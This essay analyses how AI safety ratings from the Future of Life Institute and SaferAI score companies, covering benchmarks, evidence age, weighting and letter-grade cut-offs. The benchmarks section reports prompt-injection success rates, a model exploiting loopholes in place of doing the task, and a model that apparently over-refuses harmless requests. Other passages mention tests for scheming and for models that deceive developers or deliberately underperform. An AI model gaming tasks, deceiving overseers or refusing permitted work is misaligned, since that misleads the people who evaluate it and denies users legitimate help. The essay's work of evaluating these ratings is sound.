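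Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) checked another self-reported measure, falls that cause major injuries. They found about 150,000 such falls among nursing-home residents in hospital claims from 2011 to 2015, then looked for each one in the homes' own reports. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them. A rating that relies on these reports can make a home look safer because the home keeps poorer records, and a rating of AI companies could mislead in the same way if it relies on the incidents that companies disclose.

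Better checks on AI companies may be coming. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access". It also describes the voluntary accord of September 2026, in which six US companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety practices. The assessors report to a committee of each company's board, so public raters will benefit only if the findings are published. None of the four companies in the index without a safety framework signed the accord, and those are the companies outsiders know least about.

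### What safety benchmarks measure

Benchmarks depend less on a company's word than any other evidence, because people outside the company run the tests. The Future of Life Institute uses four benchmarks in its domain for current harms.

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests of matters such as social bias, plainly dangerous requests and tricks for getting around a model's refusals.
- AIR-Bench, also run by Stanford, has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk drawn from government regulations and company policies. The score is the proportion of requests that the model appropriately refuses.
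- TrustLLM uses more than 30 sets of data to cover truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.
- The Center for AI Safety's dashboard combines six tests, including whether a model lies under pressure and whether it refuses dangerous questions about viruses.

The first three run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. On the dashboard, lower is better.

| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Dashboard | Current harms grade |
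|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
| Meta | none | none | none | none | D- |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

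xAI has the same score as Google DeepMind on three of the four and a better one on the fourth, yet it got an F and Google DeepMind a C. Reviewers evidently gave more weight to the reports about Grok's images. That seems reasonable, since a documented harm is stronger evidence of harm than a test is. But it also means that the grade cannot be read as a summary of the test results.

The averages need checking too. Google DeepMind's model scored 0.00 on BBQ, the test of social bias in HELM Safety. This is probably a technical failure, because BBQ is multiple-choice and guessing would earn some points. The 0.87 in the table matches an average that leaves out the zero. Including it would lower the figure to 0.70, close to Mistral's. The same model's overall AIR-Bench score of 0.77 is lower than its score in each of the four broad risk areas, which range from 0.81 to 0.85. If those areas cover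 the whole test, at least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different run.

A more basic doubt is whether these tests measure safety or just how capable a model is. The institute cites Ren and colleagues (2024), who gave dozens of models a general capability score based on standard tests and found that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

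The institute says the dashboard's six tests help to avoid this because their results have little correlation with general capability. This is less obvious for the calibration test, which asks models 2,500 very hard academic questions and compares how confident they are with how often they are right. Suppose two models both claim to be 90% sure of every answer. If one is right 10% of the time and the other 45%, their errors are 80 and 45 points. The second model scores much better only because it knows more. In the Summer 2026 results, errors ranged from 28.1 for Anthropic's model to 80.5 for Mistral's, and readers cannot tell from the scores alone how much of that gap comes from a difference in knowledge.

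Tests of refusal have the opposite weakness. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench. HELM Safety partly guards against this by including XSTest, which checks the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Z.ai's model had the highest AIR-Bench score and by far the lowest XSTest score, 0.46, which may mean that it also refuses many harmless requests.

Newer tests focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and suggest that there may be no single safety ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from the AI safety company Gray Swan. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an Nvidia model.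 But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exploited loopholes instead of doing the task in 62.8% of tests for this kind of cheating, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, though it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia.

### How quickly the evidence ages

The Future of Life Institute sent its files to the panel on 3 June 2026, which was also the cut-off date for evidence. By the time the grades came out, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, but the evidence on the two companies concerned Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The report's introduction mentions both newer models, so a reader could easily assume that the grades cover them. Incidents after the cut-off also can't affect the grades until the next edition.

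Evidence within one edition can also differ in age. For xAI, the institute's staff described Grok 4.1 under risk assessment, Grok 4.2 under privacy and watermarking, and Grok 4.3 in the benchmark results. They recorded the weights of Meta's best model as protected in one place and available for private hosting in another. The second entry is probably left over from when Meta's best models were the Llama series, whose weights anyone could download.

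Documents go out of date, as models do. Stelling and colleagues rescored frameworks that changed during their work, but Anthropic's third version came too late to be included. Their score for Anthropic is therefore based on an older policy than the institute's B- for the company's safety framework. Someone comparing the two ratings in the summer of 2026 could have attributed the difference to the raters' standards without realizing that the raters had read different policies.

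Raters can reduce the confusion by listing the model or document version and the date beside each piece of evidence. They could also regrade a company when it replaces its framework, instead of waiting for the next scheduled edition. That would keep grades more current, but companies in the same table would have been assessed at different times, so the table would need to show those dates too.

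## Scoring the evidence and combining the scores

Raters have to turn written evidence into scores and then combine the scores into one result. The Future of Life Institute asks experts for broad judgements and keeps each expert's grades private, while SaferAI makes 65 smaller judgements and publishes them all.

### How the institute's panel arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute picked seven reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. Some are professors of machine learning, and others specialise in governance, such as Robert Trager of Oxford, who joined for the Summer 2026 edition. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise. They read the evidence on all the indicators in a domain and give each company one letter grade for the whole domain.

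The institute does not tell reviewers how much weight to give each indicator. When scoring information sharing, one reviewer might care most about whether a company publishes its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything, while another might care most about whether it reports serious incidents to governments. The institute says this lets experts emphasise what they consider critical, but acknowledges a tension between that freedom and consistency.

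An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' points in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

An average doesn't show how far the reviewers agreed. If four reviewers grade a company's governance B, B, F and F, their points average 1.5, which is a D+. Grades of C-, C-, D+ and D+ for another company also average 1.5, although those reviewers agree that the company is mediocre. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers would see the same D+ for both.

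The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming any reviewers. Confidentiality probably helps them grade frankly, since the field is small and they may know the people they are judging. The institute's anonymous quotations only occasionally show how the reviewers differed. In risk assessment, for example, two reviewers credited OpenAI with the broadest coverage of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

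Splitting the domains among reviewers also makes it harder to compare one domain with another. A strict reviewer assigned to existential safety but not to information sharing would lower the grades only in existential safety. The institute's finding that existential safety is the industry's weakest area may therefore partly reflect who graded it. Comparing companies within a domain is more reliable, as long as the same people graded every company.

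Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it contains. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four, so if reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each one would count for 1.7% of the overall score in information sharing and 4.2% in existential safety. Answering the institute's survey is one of the information sharing indicators, so going from the worst mark to the best on it would then add only about 0.07 to a company's overall score. A reviewer annoyed by a company's silence could give it more weight.

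### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from a scheme for managing AI risk that borrows from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion has a checklist. A scorer compares the company's safety framework with the checklist and chooses one of seven scores.

| Score | What the framework does |
|---|---|
| 0% | Does not mention the matter |
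| 10% | Barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | Addresses part of it, with few details |
| 50% | Addresses it moderately well, with important gaps |
| 75% | Addresses it in substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Covers it comprehensively |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard |

A firm promise, such as "we will", scores higher than a loose one, such as "we may consider". On some criteria a company can earn credit in either of two ways, such as by doing a thorough evaluation itself or by having outsiders do it, and the higher score counts.

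For example, the first criterion is whether the framework covers the main risks that researchers have identified. The checklist lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and loss of control over AI, including AI that does AI research by itself. Companies also get credit for breaking loss of control down into more specific dangers, such as models that copy themselves or deceive their developers, and for explaining how they chose their list of risks.

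OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 75%. Google DeepMind covered more of the listed risks than any other company. OpenAI stood out for dividing up the risks of autonomous AI, with separate entries for models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that undermine safeguards. Anthropic, xAI and the coding company Magic got 50%, and six companies got 25%. Cohere got 10%; it rejected several risks because it considered the research immature.

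Google DeepMind's 75% is averaged with its 10% on the second criterion, which covers whether companies justify leaving risks out. The average, 42.5%, has a 40% weight in the risk-identification score. Looking for unknown risks has a 20% weight, and Google DeepMind scored 0% on it. Working out how each risk could lead to harm has the remaining 40% weight, and the company scored 13% on it.

0.4 × 42.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 13 = 22.2

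The dimension score is therefore 22%. Each of the four dimensions counts for a quarter of the overall score, so the first criterion counts for 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%, of the total.

For all 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues publish the score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, which come to more than 100,000 words. Readers can use this material to challenge particular scores. For example, Google DeepMind scored 10% for justifying exclusions, but under the checklist, a company can also satisfy this criterion by covering all the listed risks and breaking down loss of control. Stelling and colleagues describe Google DeepMind as the only company to cover all four of the risk areas they suggest, and credit it with breaking down loss of control. A reader could reasonably argue for 50%, which would raise the company's overall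 score from 20% to 22%, past Meta's 21%.

Detailed scores also make it possible to trace changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), an evidence sheet from July, applied the same criterion to five companies and gave Google DeepMind 25%. After the company added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, its score rose to 75%. Meta's score for the whole dimension fell from 33% to 23% over the same period. The two tables alone don't show whether Meta's text had changed or the scorers had read it differently.

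### Who checks the scorers

One SaferAI researcher scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another scored risk governance. Two more researchers then reviewed every score, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This review catches mistakes and keeps scoring consistent across companies, but a reviewer who has already seen a score of 25% may be less likely to propose 75% than one who hasn't seen it.

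*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a more demanding procedure, in which two authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and the whole team discussed every disagreement until it settled on a score. The team traced much of the initial disagreement to vague commitments and differences in how much detail the companies published. Having two people score everything takes more work, but it shows how often careful readers differ before they discuss the evidence. A rater that cannot do this for every score could have a second person score a random sample and publish the rate of agreement.

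The institute's reviewers also grade separately, but the institute averages their grades instead of asking them to settle their differences. Averaging preserves minority views and keeps a persuasive reviewer from swaying the others. It also preserves mistakes that a discussion would probably catch, such as a reviewer overlooking a document.

### SaferAI's results and the peer ceiling

Anthropic and OpenAI scored well above the other ten companies, though neither reached 50% in any dimension. In the table, risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

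| | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
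| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% | 51% |

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Among the companies not shown, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI's July 2026 update may have changed these scores.

Anthropic's framework scored 34%, about a third of the available credit, against an ideal that Stelling and colleagues call "aspirational". The score does not measure how safe the company is, or how many of the steps needed to prevent a disaster it has taken. Part of the shortfall may reflect how young AI risk management is.

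The peer ceiling is a more modest yardstick. Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion and combined these scores with the usual weights. A company that copied the strongest provision on every criterion would score 51%. Companies cannot easily call these provisions impractical, since a competitor has already adopted each one. The ceiling is highest in governance, at 75%, because each good practice exists at some company. Naver, for example, scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk, although its framework scored 10% overall.

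The published ceiling of 28% for risk analysis looks too low, because it equals OpenAI's score in that dimension, and combining the best scores from different companies should give a higher figure. An appendix divides the dimension into two parts. Setting a limit on acceptable risk has a weight of 35% and a best combined score of 23%, and turning that limit into measurable thresholds has a weight of 65% and a best combined score of 48%.

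0.35 × 23 + 0.65 × 48 = 39

The 39% is approximate because the appendix seems to use slightly older scores. It would put the overall ceiling at about 54% and double the gap between the median company and the ceiling in this dimension, from 11 points to 22. Stelling and colleagues took the low ceiling as a sign that the industry lacks robust methods for analysing risk. With the corrected figure, companies could improve more by copying one another than that interpretation implies.

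### What the weights change

Changing a weight and recalculating is the easiest way to see how much it matters. The institute publishes letter grades for the domains but not their exact scores, so the calculations below convert the letters back into points, and the results are illustrations, not corrected grades. Each letter covers a range of scores, and the institute seems to round down, since it gives Anthropic's 2.66 a C+ although a B- is worth 2.7. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55 instead of 2.66, and the letters understate every other company's score as well.

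| Company | Published score | Average of six letters | Without current harms | Without existential safety | Weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.80 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.26 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 2.14 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.26 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.68 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.82 | F |
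| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.28 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | F |

The order of the top four hardly depends on the weights. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as good as Meta's. OpenAI scores slightly higher than Anthropic in risk assessment, but both have a C+. Mistral never has a better letter grade than DeepSeek, so it would be at or near the bottom under almost any weights.

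The order in between is less secure. Without the current-harms domain, xAI's letter grades average 0.54, ahead of Alibaba Cloud at 0.48 and Z.ai at 0.34, though xAI ranks behind both in the published ranking. xAI's published score of 0.65 allows a more careful check, because its six domain scores must add up to about 3.9 points. Its F for current harms could be worth from 0 to just under 0.7, so its other five domains average between 0.64 and 0.78. The same reasoning gives 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai. Without current harms, xAI would catch up with the two Chinese companies, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would pass them.

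The letter grades can be misleading. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got the same letter in five domains, and Alibaba Cloud got the better one in governance, yet Z.ai scored higher overall, 0.88 to 0.87. Z.ai must have scored higher in at least one domain where their letters match, most likely where both got an F, because an F covers a wider range of scores than any other letter.

The index's best-known finding, that no company scored above a C+, depends on including the existential safety domain. Without it, Anthropic would average a B-, whether the average is calculated from its letter grades (2.80) or worked back from its published score (2.85 to 2.93). The institute says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential safety, and that it included the domain because prominent researchers consider planning for such risks a pressing need. A reader who thinks these risks are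 remote could fairly regard Anthropic as a B- company, while one who thinks they matter more than everything else would put it closer to a D+.

SaferAI's ranking is even more sensitive at the top. If governance did not count, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, averaging 32.7% to Anthropic's 29.3%. Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at 23.3%, so Meta's one-point lead comes entirely from governance. Google DeepMind would pass Meta if the weight on risk treatment rose from 25% to more than about 34%.

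These margins are also small compared with ordinary revisions to the scores. OpenAI gets 35% for governance in the paper's main results but 39% in the appendix, where the totals are apparently from an earlier round of scoring. Since a dimension's score can move by four points between rounds, a one-point overall lead is weak evidence that a company has the better framework.

### When a strong result makes up for a weak one

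Averaging lets a strong result in one domain offset a weak one in another. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) illustrates this with two imaginary countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6, although the first country does badly on three of the four indicators.

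An overall score can also hide changes between editions. Anthropic's overall score from the Future of Life Institute barely moved between December 2025 and July 2026, but its grades improved in four domains and got worse in two. Its grade for risk assessment, which covers how well a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, fell from a B to a C+.

The letter grades also help explain why xAI's overall score fell by 0.52 points. xAI already had an F for current harms in December, so reviewers' reaction to Grok's images of children could have lowered its score in that domain by at most 0.7 points, or its overall score by 0.12. Most of the fall must have come from other domains. Information sharing, which includes the unanswered survey, dropped from C to D, and governance dropped from D to F.

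Letting a high score offset a low one can be reasonable when two measures are alternatives, because a company that does one very well may not need the other. This is why SaferAI sometimes counts only the better result. Offsetting is harder to defend when each measure depends on the other. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% on explaining how its tests would match the efforts of real attackers and 0% on stating how often it would run them. Thorough tests are of little use if the company runs them too late, but the 90% still raises the combined score for this part of the framework, which came to 36%.

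A rater can limit offsetting by setting a minimum for each area. Euro NCAP, which runs Europe's best-known crash-test programme, sets minimum scores in every area it assesses for each star rating, so a car that protects its occupants very well but pedestrians badly cannot get five stars. The strictest version of this rule caps the overall grade at the grade of the weakest domain. The institute would then give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. This would stop good information sharing from offsetting weak plans on existential safety, but Meta and Mistral would have the same grade, and Meta could improve in five domains without raising its grade.

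*Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes an AI Pluralism Index that calculates two averages, one from only the indicators that have evidence and one that counts the rest as zero. A company that has evidence for four of ten indicators and averages 0.8 on those four would score 0.8 by the first method and 0.32 by the second. For purchasing and safety-critical uses, the paper recommends using the lower figure and setting minimums for the overall score, for each group of indicators and for the share of indicators that have evidence. A company then could not pass by being open only about what it does well.

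Another remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them and, for four scores, takes the fourth root of the product. The OECD's first country then gets about 2.1 and its second still gets 6. A geometric mean also rewards improvement where it is most needed, because adding a point to a low score raises the mean more than adding a point to a high one.

The geometric mean of SaferAI's four dimension scores is 33.0% for OpenAI and 32.4% for Anthropic. OpenAI would lead because its scores are more even. The institute could not use this method without changing its scale, because the method multiplies scores and an F is worth 0, so a single F would give a company 0 overall. Six of the nine companies have at least one F. The institute would have to give an F a small positive value, and the choice of value would strongly affect the results.

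A rater can also deduct points for particular failures. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which rates countries, scores 37 indicators and uses one more as a penalty. A country loses 4% of its score for one documented case in which its government used an AI system that posed an unacceptable risk to human rights or democracy, and up to 10% for four or more. The stated aim is to keep strengths elsewhere from offsetting such failures, but a 10% penalty only partly prevents this. A country with 80 points and four cases drops to 72 and still ranks above a country with 70 points and none. A 10% penalty would lower Anthropic's score from 2.66 to 2.39, still a C+.

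When testing models, a rater may care more about the worst result than the average. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a dashboard for judging models against the EU's code of practice. The dashboard tests each item under several conditions and lets the user choose between the average and the lowest score. If a model scores 90, 85 and 20 on one item, the average is 65 and the lowest score is 20. The lowest score is the better guide to deliberate misuse, since an attacker needs only one method that works, while the average is the better guide to what ordinary users will meet.

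The dashboard can also account for the model's capability by combining the safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, both out of 100, using a weight *w* between 0 and 1.

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Take a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60. When *w* is 0, only safety counts and the result is 80. When *w* is 0.5, the result is √(80 × 40), or about 57, and when *w* is 1, it is 40. Higher capability lowers the result because a more capable model can do more harm when its safeguards fail. However, a developer could raise the score by releasing a weaker model with the same safeguards.

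Artificial Analysis's safety index combines a score for refusing harmful requests with a score for answering harmless ones, so that a model that refuses everything does not get the top score. It uses a mean that gives more weight to refusals. The score of a model that refuses everything depends on the kind of mean. If refusals counted for two-thirds, an ordinary average would give the model 67 out of 100, while a geometric mean would give it 0.

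### Why raters disagree about the same company

SaferAI puts Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead. Investors have faced the same kind of disagreement for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six ESG raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's is 0.92.

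Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted all the raters' indicators into common categories to make them comparable. They then divided the disagreement into scope, measurement and weight. Scope is what a rater includes, such as whether it considers lobbying. Measurement is how it judges an issue, such as whether it assesses labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of court cases. Weight is how much each issue counts. Measurement explained 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%.

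Much of the disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta comes from differences in scope, which do little harm as long as readers know that the raters are answering different questions. Disagreement over measurement is more worrying because raters are assessing the same thing and reaching different conclusions.

The institute's safety-frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators, which allows a rough comparison of how the two groups score. In December 2025 the institute's panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for their frameworks, and Meta a D+. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI therefore scored Google DeepMind close to Meta, whereas the panel graded it level with Anthropic and OpenAI. Differences in scope cannot explain this disagreement, since both groups were looking at the same aspects of the same kind of document.

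Different weights cannot explain the disagreement either. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind below OpenAI in all four dimensions, so no set of weights could make their overall scores equal. Unless the two groups read different versions of the frameworks, the disagreement must come from measurement, with the institute's panel judging Google DeepMind's framework more favourably than SaferAI did.

One possible reason is what Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon call the rater effect. They found that raters who scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others too, as if their general impression of the company had influenced the individual scores. A reviewer who knows Google DeepMind for its safety research may read a vague sentence in its framework more generously than the same sentence in Meta's. SaferAI's checklists should reduce this effect, although its scorers also knew which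 company they were scoring.

The disagreement between AI raters is still modest. Five companies appear in both SaferAI's table and the institute's Summer 2026 index, and the two rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. The rank correlation is 0.9, though five companies provide only weak evidence. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon could trace the sources of disagreement between ESG raters because they had each rater's scores for individual indicators. SaferAI publishes indicator scores, but the institute's panel grades only whole domains, so nobody can do the same for the AI Safety Index.

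## Turning a score into a letter, a star or a colour

Few people know what a score of 2.28 out of 4.3 means, so raters use cut-offs to translate scores into letters, stars or words. A cut-off makes a tiny difference look important when two scores fall on either side of it, and a grade hides larger differences between the scores within it.

### Small changes that cross a cut-off

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ to C and marked the change with a downward arrow. OpenAI's score had fallen from 2.31 in December to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but it kept its letter and got no arrow.

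| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | Up |
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | None |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Down |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | None |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | Down |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | Down |
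| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Down |

Meta's upgrade was also narrow, since a D+ starts at 1.3. Google DeepMind would have dropped to a C- if it had lost another 0.02 points.

A change of 0.03 is too small to show that OpenAI's safety practices got worse overall. Suppose four reviewers graded each domain. If one of them had given OpenAI a C+ instead of a C in a single domain, the domain's average would have risen by 0.3 ÷ 4, or 0.075, and the overall score by a sixth of that, or 0.0125. Two such changes would have kept the overall grade at C+. The panel changed by more than that, because two of December's eight reviewers left and a new one joined. The domain grades are more informative. OpenAI's grades fell in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and rose in current harms and existential safety.

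The letters are just as misleading over a longer period. OpenAI's last three grades from the Future of Life Institute were C, C+ and C, which suggest that it made some progress and then lost it all. Its scores were 2.10 in the July 2025 edition, then 2.31 and 2.28, so it kept most of the gain.

The institute's staff seem to have misapplied the same cut-off. The table in the July 2026 edition gives OpenAI a C, but the text above it gives a C+ for the same score of 2.28. The table is probably right, since it matches how the institute grades every other company, and Axios reported a C. Anyone who quoted the text would have reported no change in OpenAI's grade.

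A rater could prevent some of these flips by letting a company keep its old letter until its score is 0.05 past the cut-off. OpenAI would then have kept its C+ and Meta its D. But a newcomer scoring 2.28 would get a C while OpenAI had a C+ for the same score. A simpler option would be to base the arrows on the scores and show one only for a change of at least 0.1. OpenAI would then lose its arrow and Alibaba Cloud would gain one.

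### Rounding down or to the nearest letter

The institute also rounds scores down when it assigns letter grades. All 24 overall grades in the tables of its last three editions fit the rule that a company gets the highest letter whose value its score has reached.

Rounding to the nearest letter would change six of the nine grades.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
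| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The news stories would then have reported a B- for the leader and a single fail instead of three, on exactly the same evidence.

Rounding down makes sense if a letter stands for a standard that a company has to reach, but less sense if it is meant to summarise what the reviewers thought. If two reviewers give a company a B- and a third gives it a C+, the average of 2.57 rounds down to a C+, although most reviewers chose the higher grade. I expect most readers to assume that the letter is a summary, so raters have a reason to print their rounding rule next to the grades.

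The lowest grade needs care because an F covers a wide range of scores. xAI missed a D- by 0.05, and its score is closer to Alibaba Cloud's D- than to Mistral's F. Mistral would still get an F if its score doubled. An extra grade for scores between 0.35 and 0.7 would separate xAI and DeepSeek from Mistral, though school grading has no familiar letter for it.

### SaferAI's words

In its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI attached words to scores out of 5. A company needed more than 4 for "strong" risk management, according to SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. Anthropic's 2.2 was "moderate", and the labels below that were "weak" and "very weak". If the other bands were also one point wide, "moderate" started at 2 and "weak" at 1.

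By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to percentages. Anthropic came first again, with 35%, but this time its label was "weak". That label fits the old bands, because 35% of five points is 1.75. Converted to percentages, those bands would end "very weak" at 20% and "weak" at 40%, although SaferAI may have set the new cut-offs differently. Anthropic's fall from "moderate" to "weak" may partly reflect a change in method, because SaferAI had meanwhile stopped counting system cards and research papers. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports Google DeepMind's complaint that the new ratings left out some of its safety work.

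A word like "weak" is easier to understand than a letter because readers don't need to know the scale, but they still need to know what the company is being compared with. SaferAI compares companies with an ideal drawn from much older industries, so a company could be rated "weak" and still be doing most of what anyone in AI knows how to do.

Stelling and colleagues published their December 2025 results as percentages. Under these bands, several companies would have been close to a cut-off. Google DeepMind's 20% would barely have counted as "weak", while the 18% that Microsoft and Amazon each scored would have been "very weak". A single disputed criterion can move Google DeepMind's total by two points, which is the entire gap between these scores.

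### When fewer grades tell the public more

A rater with an exact score could publish it. Gray Swan's tracker of AI agents does something close to this, and iAfrica reports its prompt-injection results as percentages, 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Those figures need no letter because a reader can tell what they measure. A score of 2.66 from the Future of Life Institute doesn't measure anything as concrete, and its second decimal suggests more precision than a panel of seven can provide.

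*Coarse Grades* (2018), by the economists Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen, gives a less obvious reason for using few grades. They consider a certifier that can measure quality exactly and wants the public to know as much as possible, but can only rate firms that apply. Applying costs a firm something, such as a fee. The public judges unrated firms by the average quality it expects among them.

Suppose companies have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that getting rated is as bad for a company as losing 20 points of reputation. If the rater publishes exact scores, every company below 40 stays unrated. The public then values an unrated company at 20, the average of scores from 0 to 40. A company with a true score of 30 would be left with the equivalent of 10 points if rated, so it does better unrated.

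Now suppose the rater publishes exact scores only from 50 upwards and gives every company from 20 to 50 the same "Pass". The public values a Pass at 35, the average for that group, which leaves 15 after the cost. Only companies below 20 remain unrated, and the public values them at 10. The company with a true score of 30 now applies, because the Pass groups it with better companies.

The public knows less than before about companies that score between 40 and 50, but much more about those below 40. If people guess that each company's score is the middle of its group, their average error across all companies falls from 4 points to 3.25. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that the best coarse scheme beats exact scores in general, and that the best scheme is sometimes just pass or fail.

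The example depends on what companies expect each other to do. If no company below 50 applied, the public would value an unrated company at 25. A company with a Pass would still be left with only 15 after the cost, so none would want to be the first to apply.

This argument does not justify the letters in the AI Safety Index, because the companies can't opt out. When a rater will grade companies whether or not they agree, replacing scores with letters only removes information. The institute avoids this by also printing the scores, although many news stories leave them out.

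Broad grades may encourage more companies to take part in ratings that need their consent. MLCommons lets developers keep their systems out of its AILuminate results, so its five broad grades may persuade some developers of mediocre systems to stay in, though others still withdraw. The same would apply to a voluntary audit with a published result, since a score out of 100 might attract only the companies that expected to do well.

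The survey is an in-between case, since companies choose whether to answer it. A company with an embarrassing whistleblowing policy might be more willing to disclose it if doing so could not lower its letter grade. I doubt that this effect is large, because reviewers could still criticise the policy in writing.

### A fixed standard or a curve

A rater can grade each company against a fixed standard or against the other companies, as schools do when they grade on a curve. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers absolute scales, and the best company has earned a C+ in each of the last three editions, with scores of 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66. These grades suggest that the panel thinks even the industry's leader falls well short of good practice.

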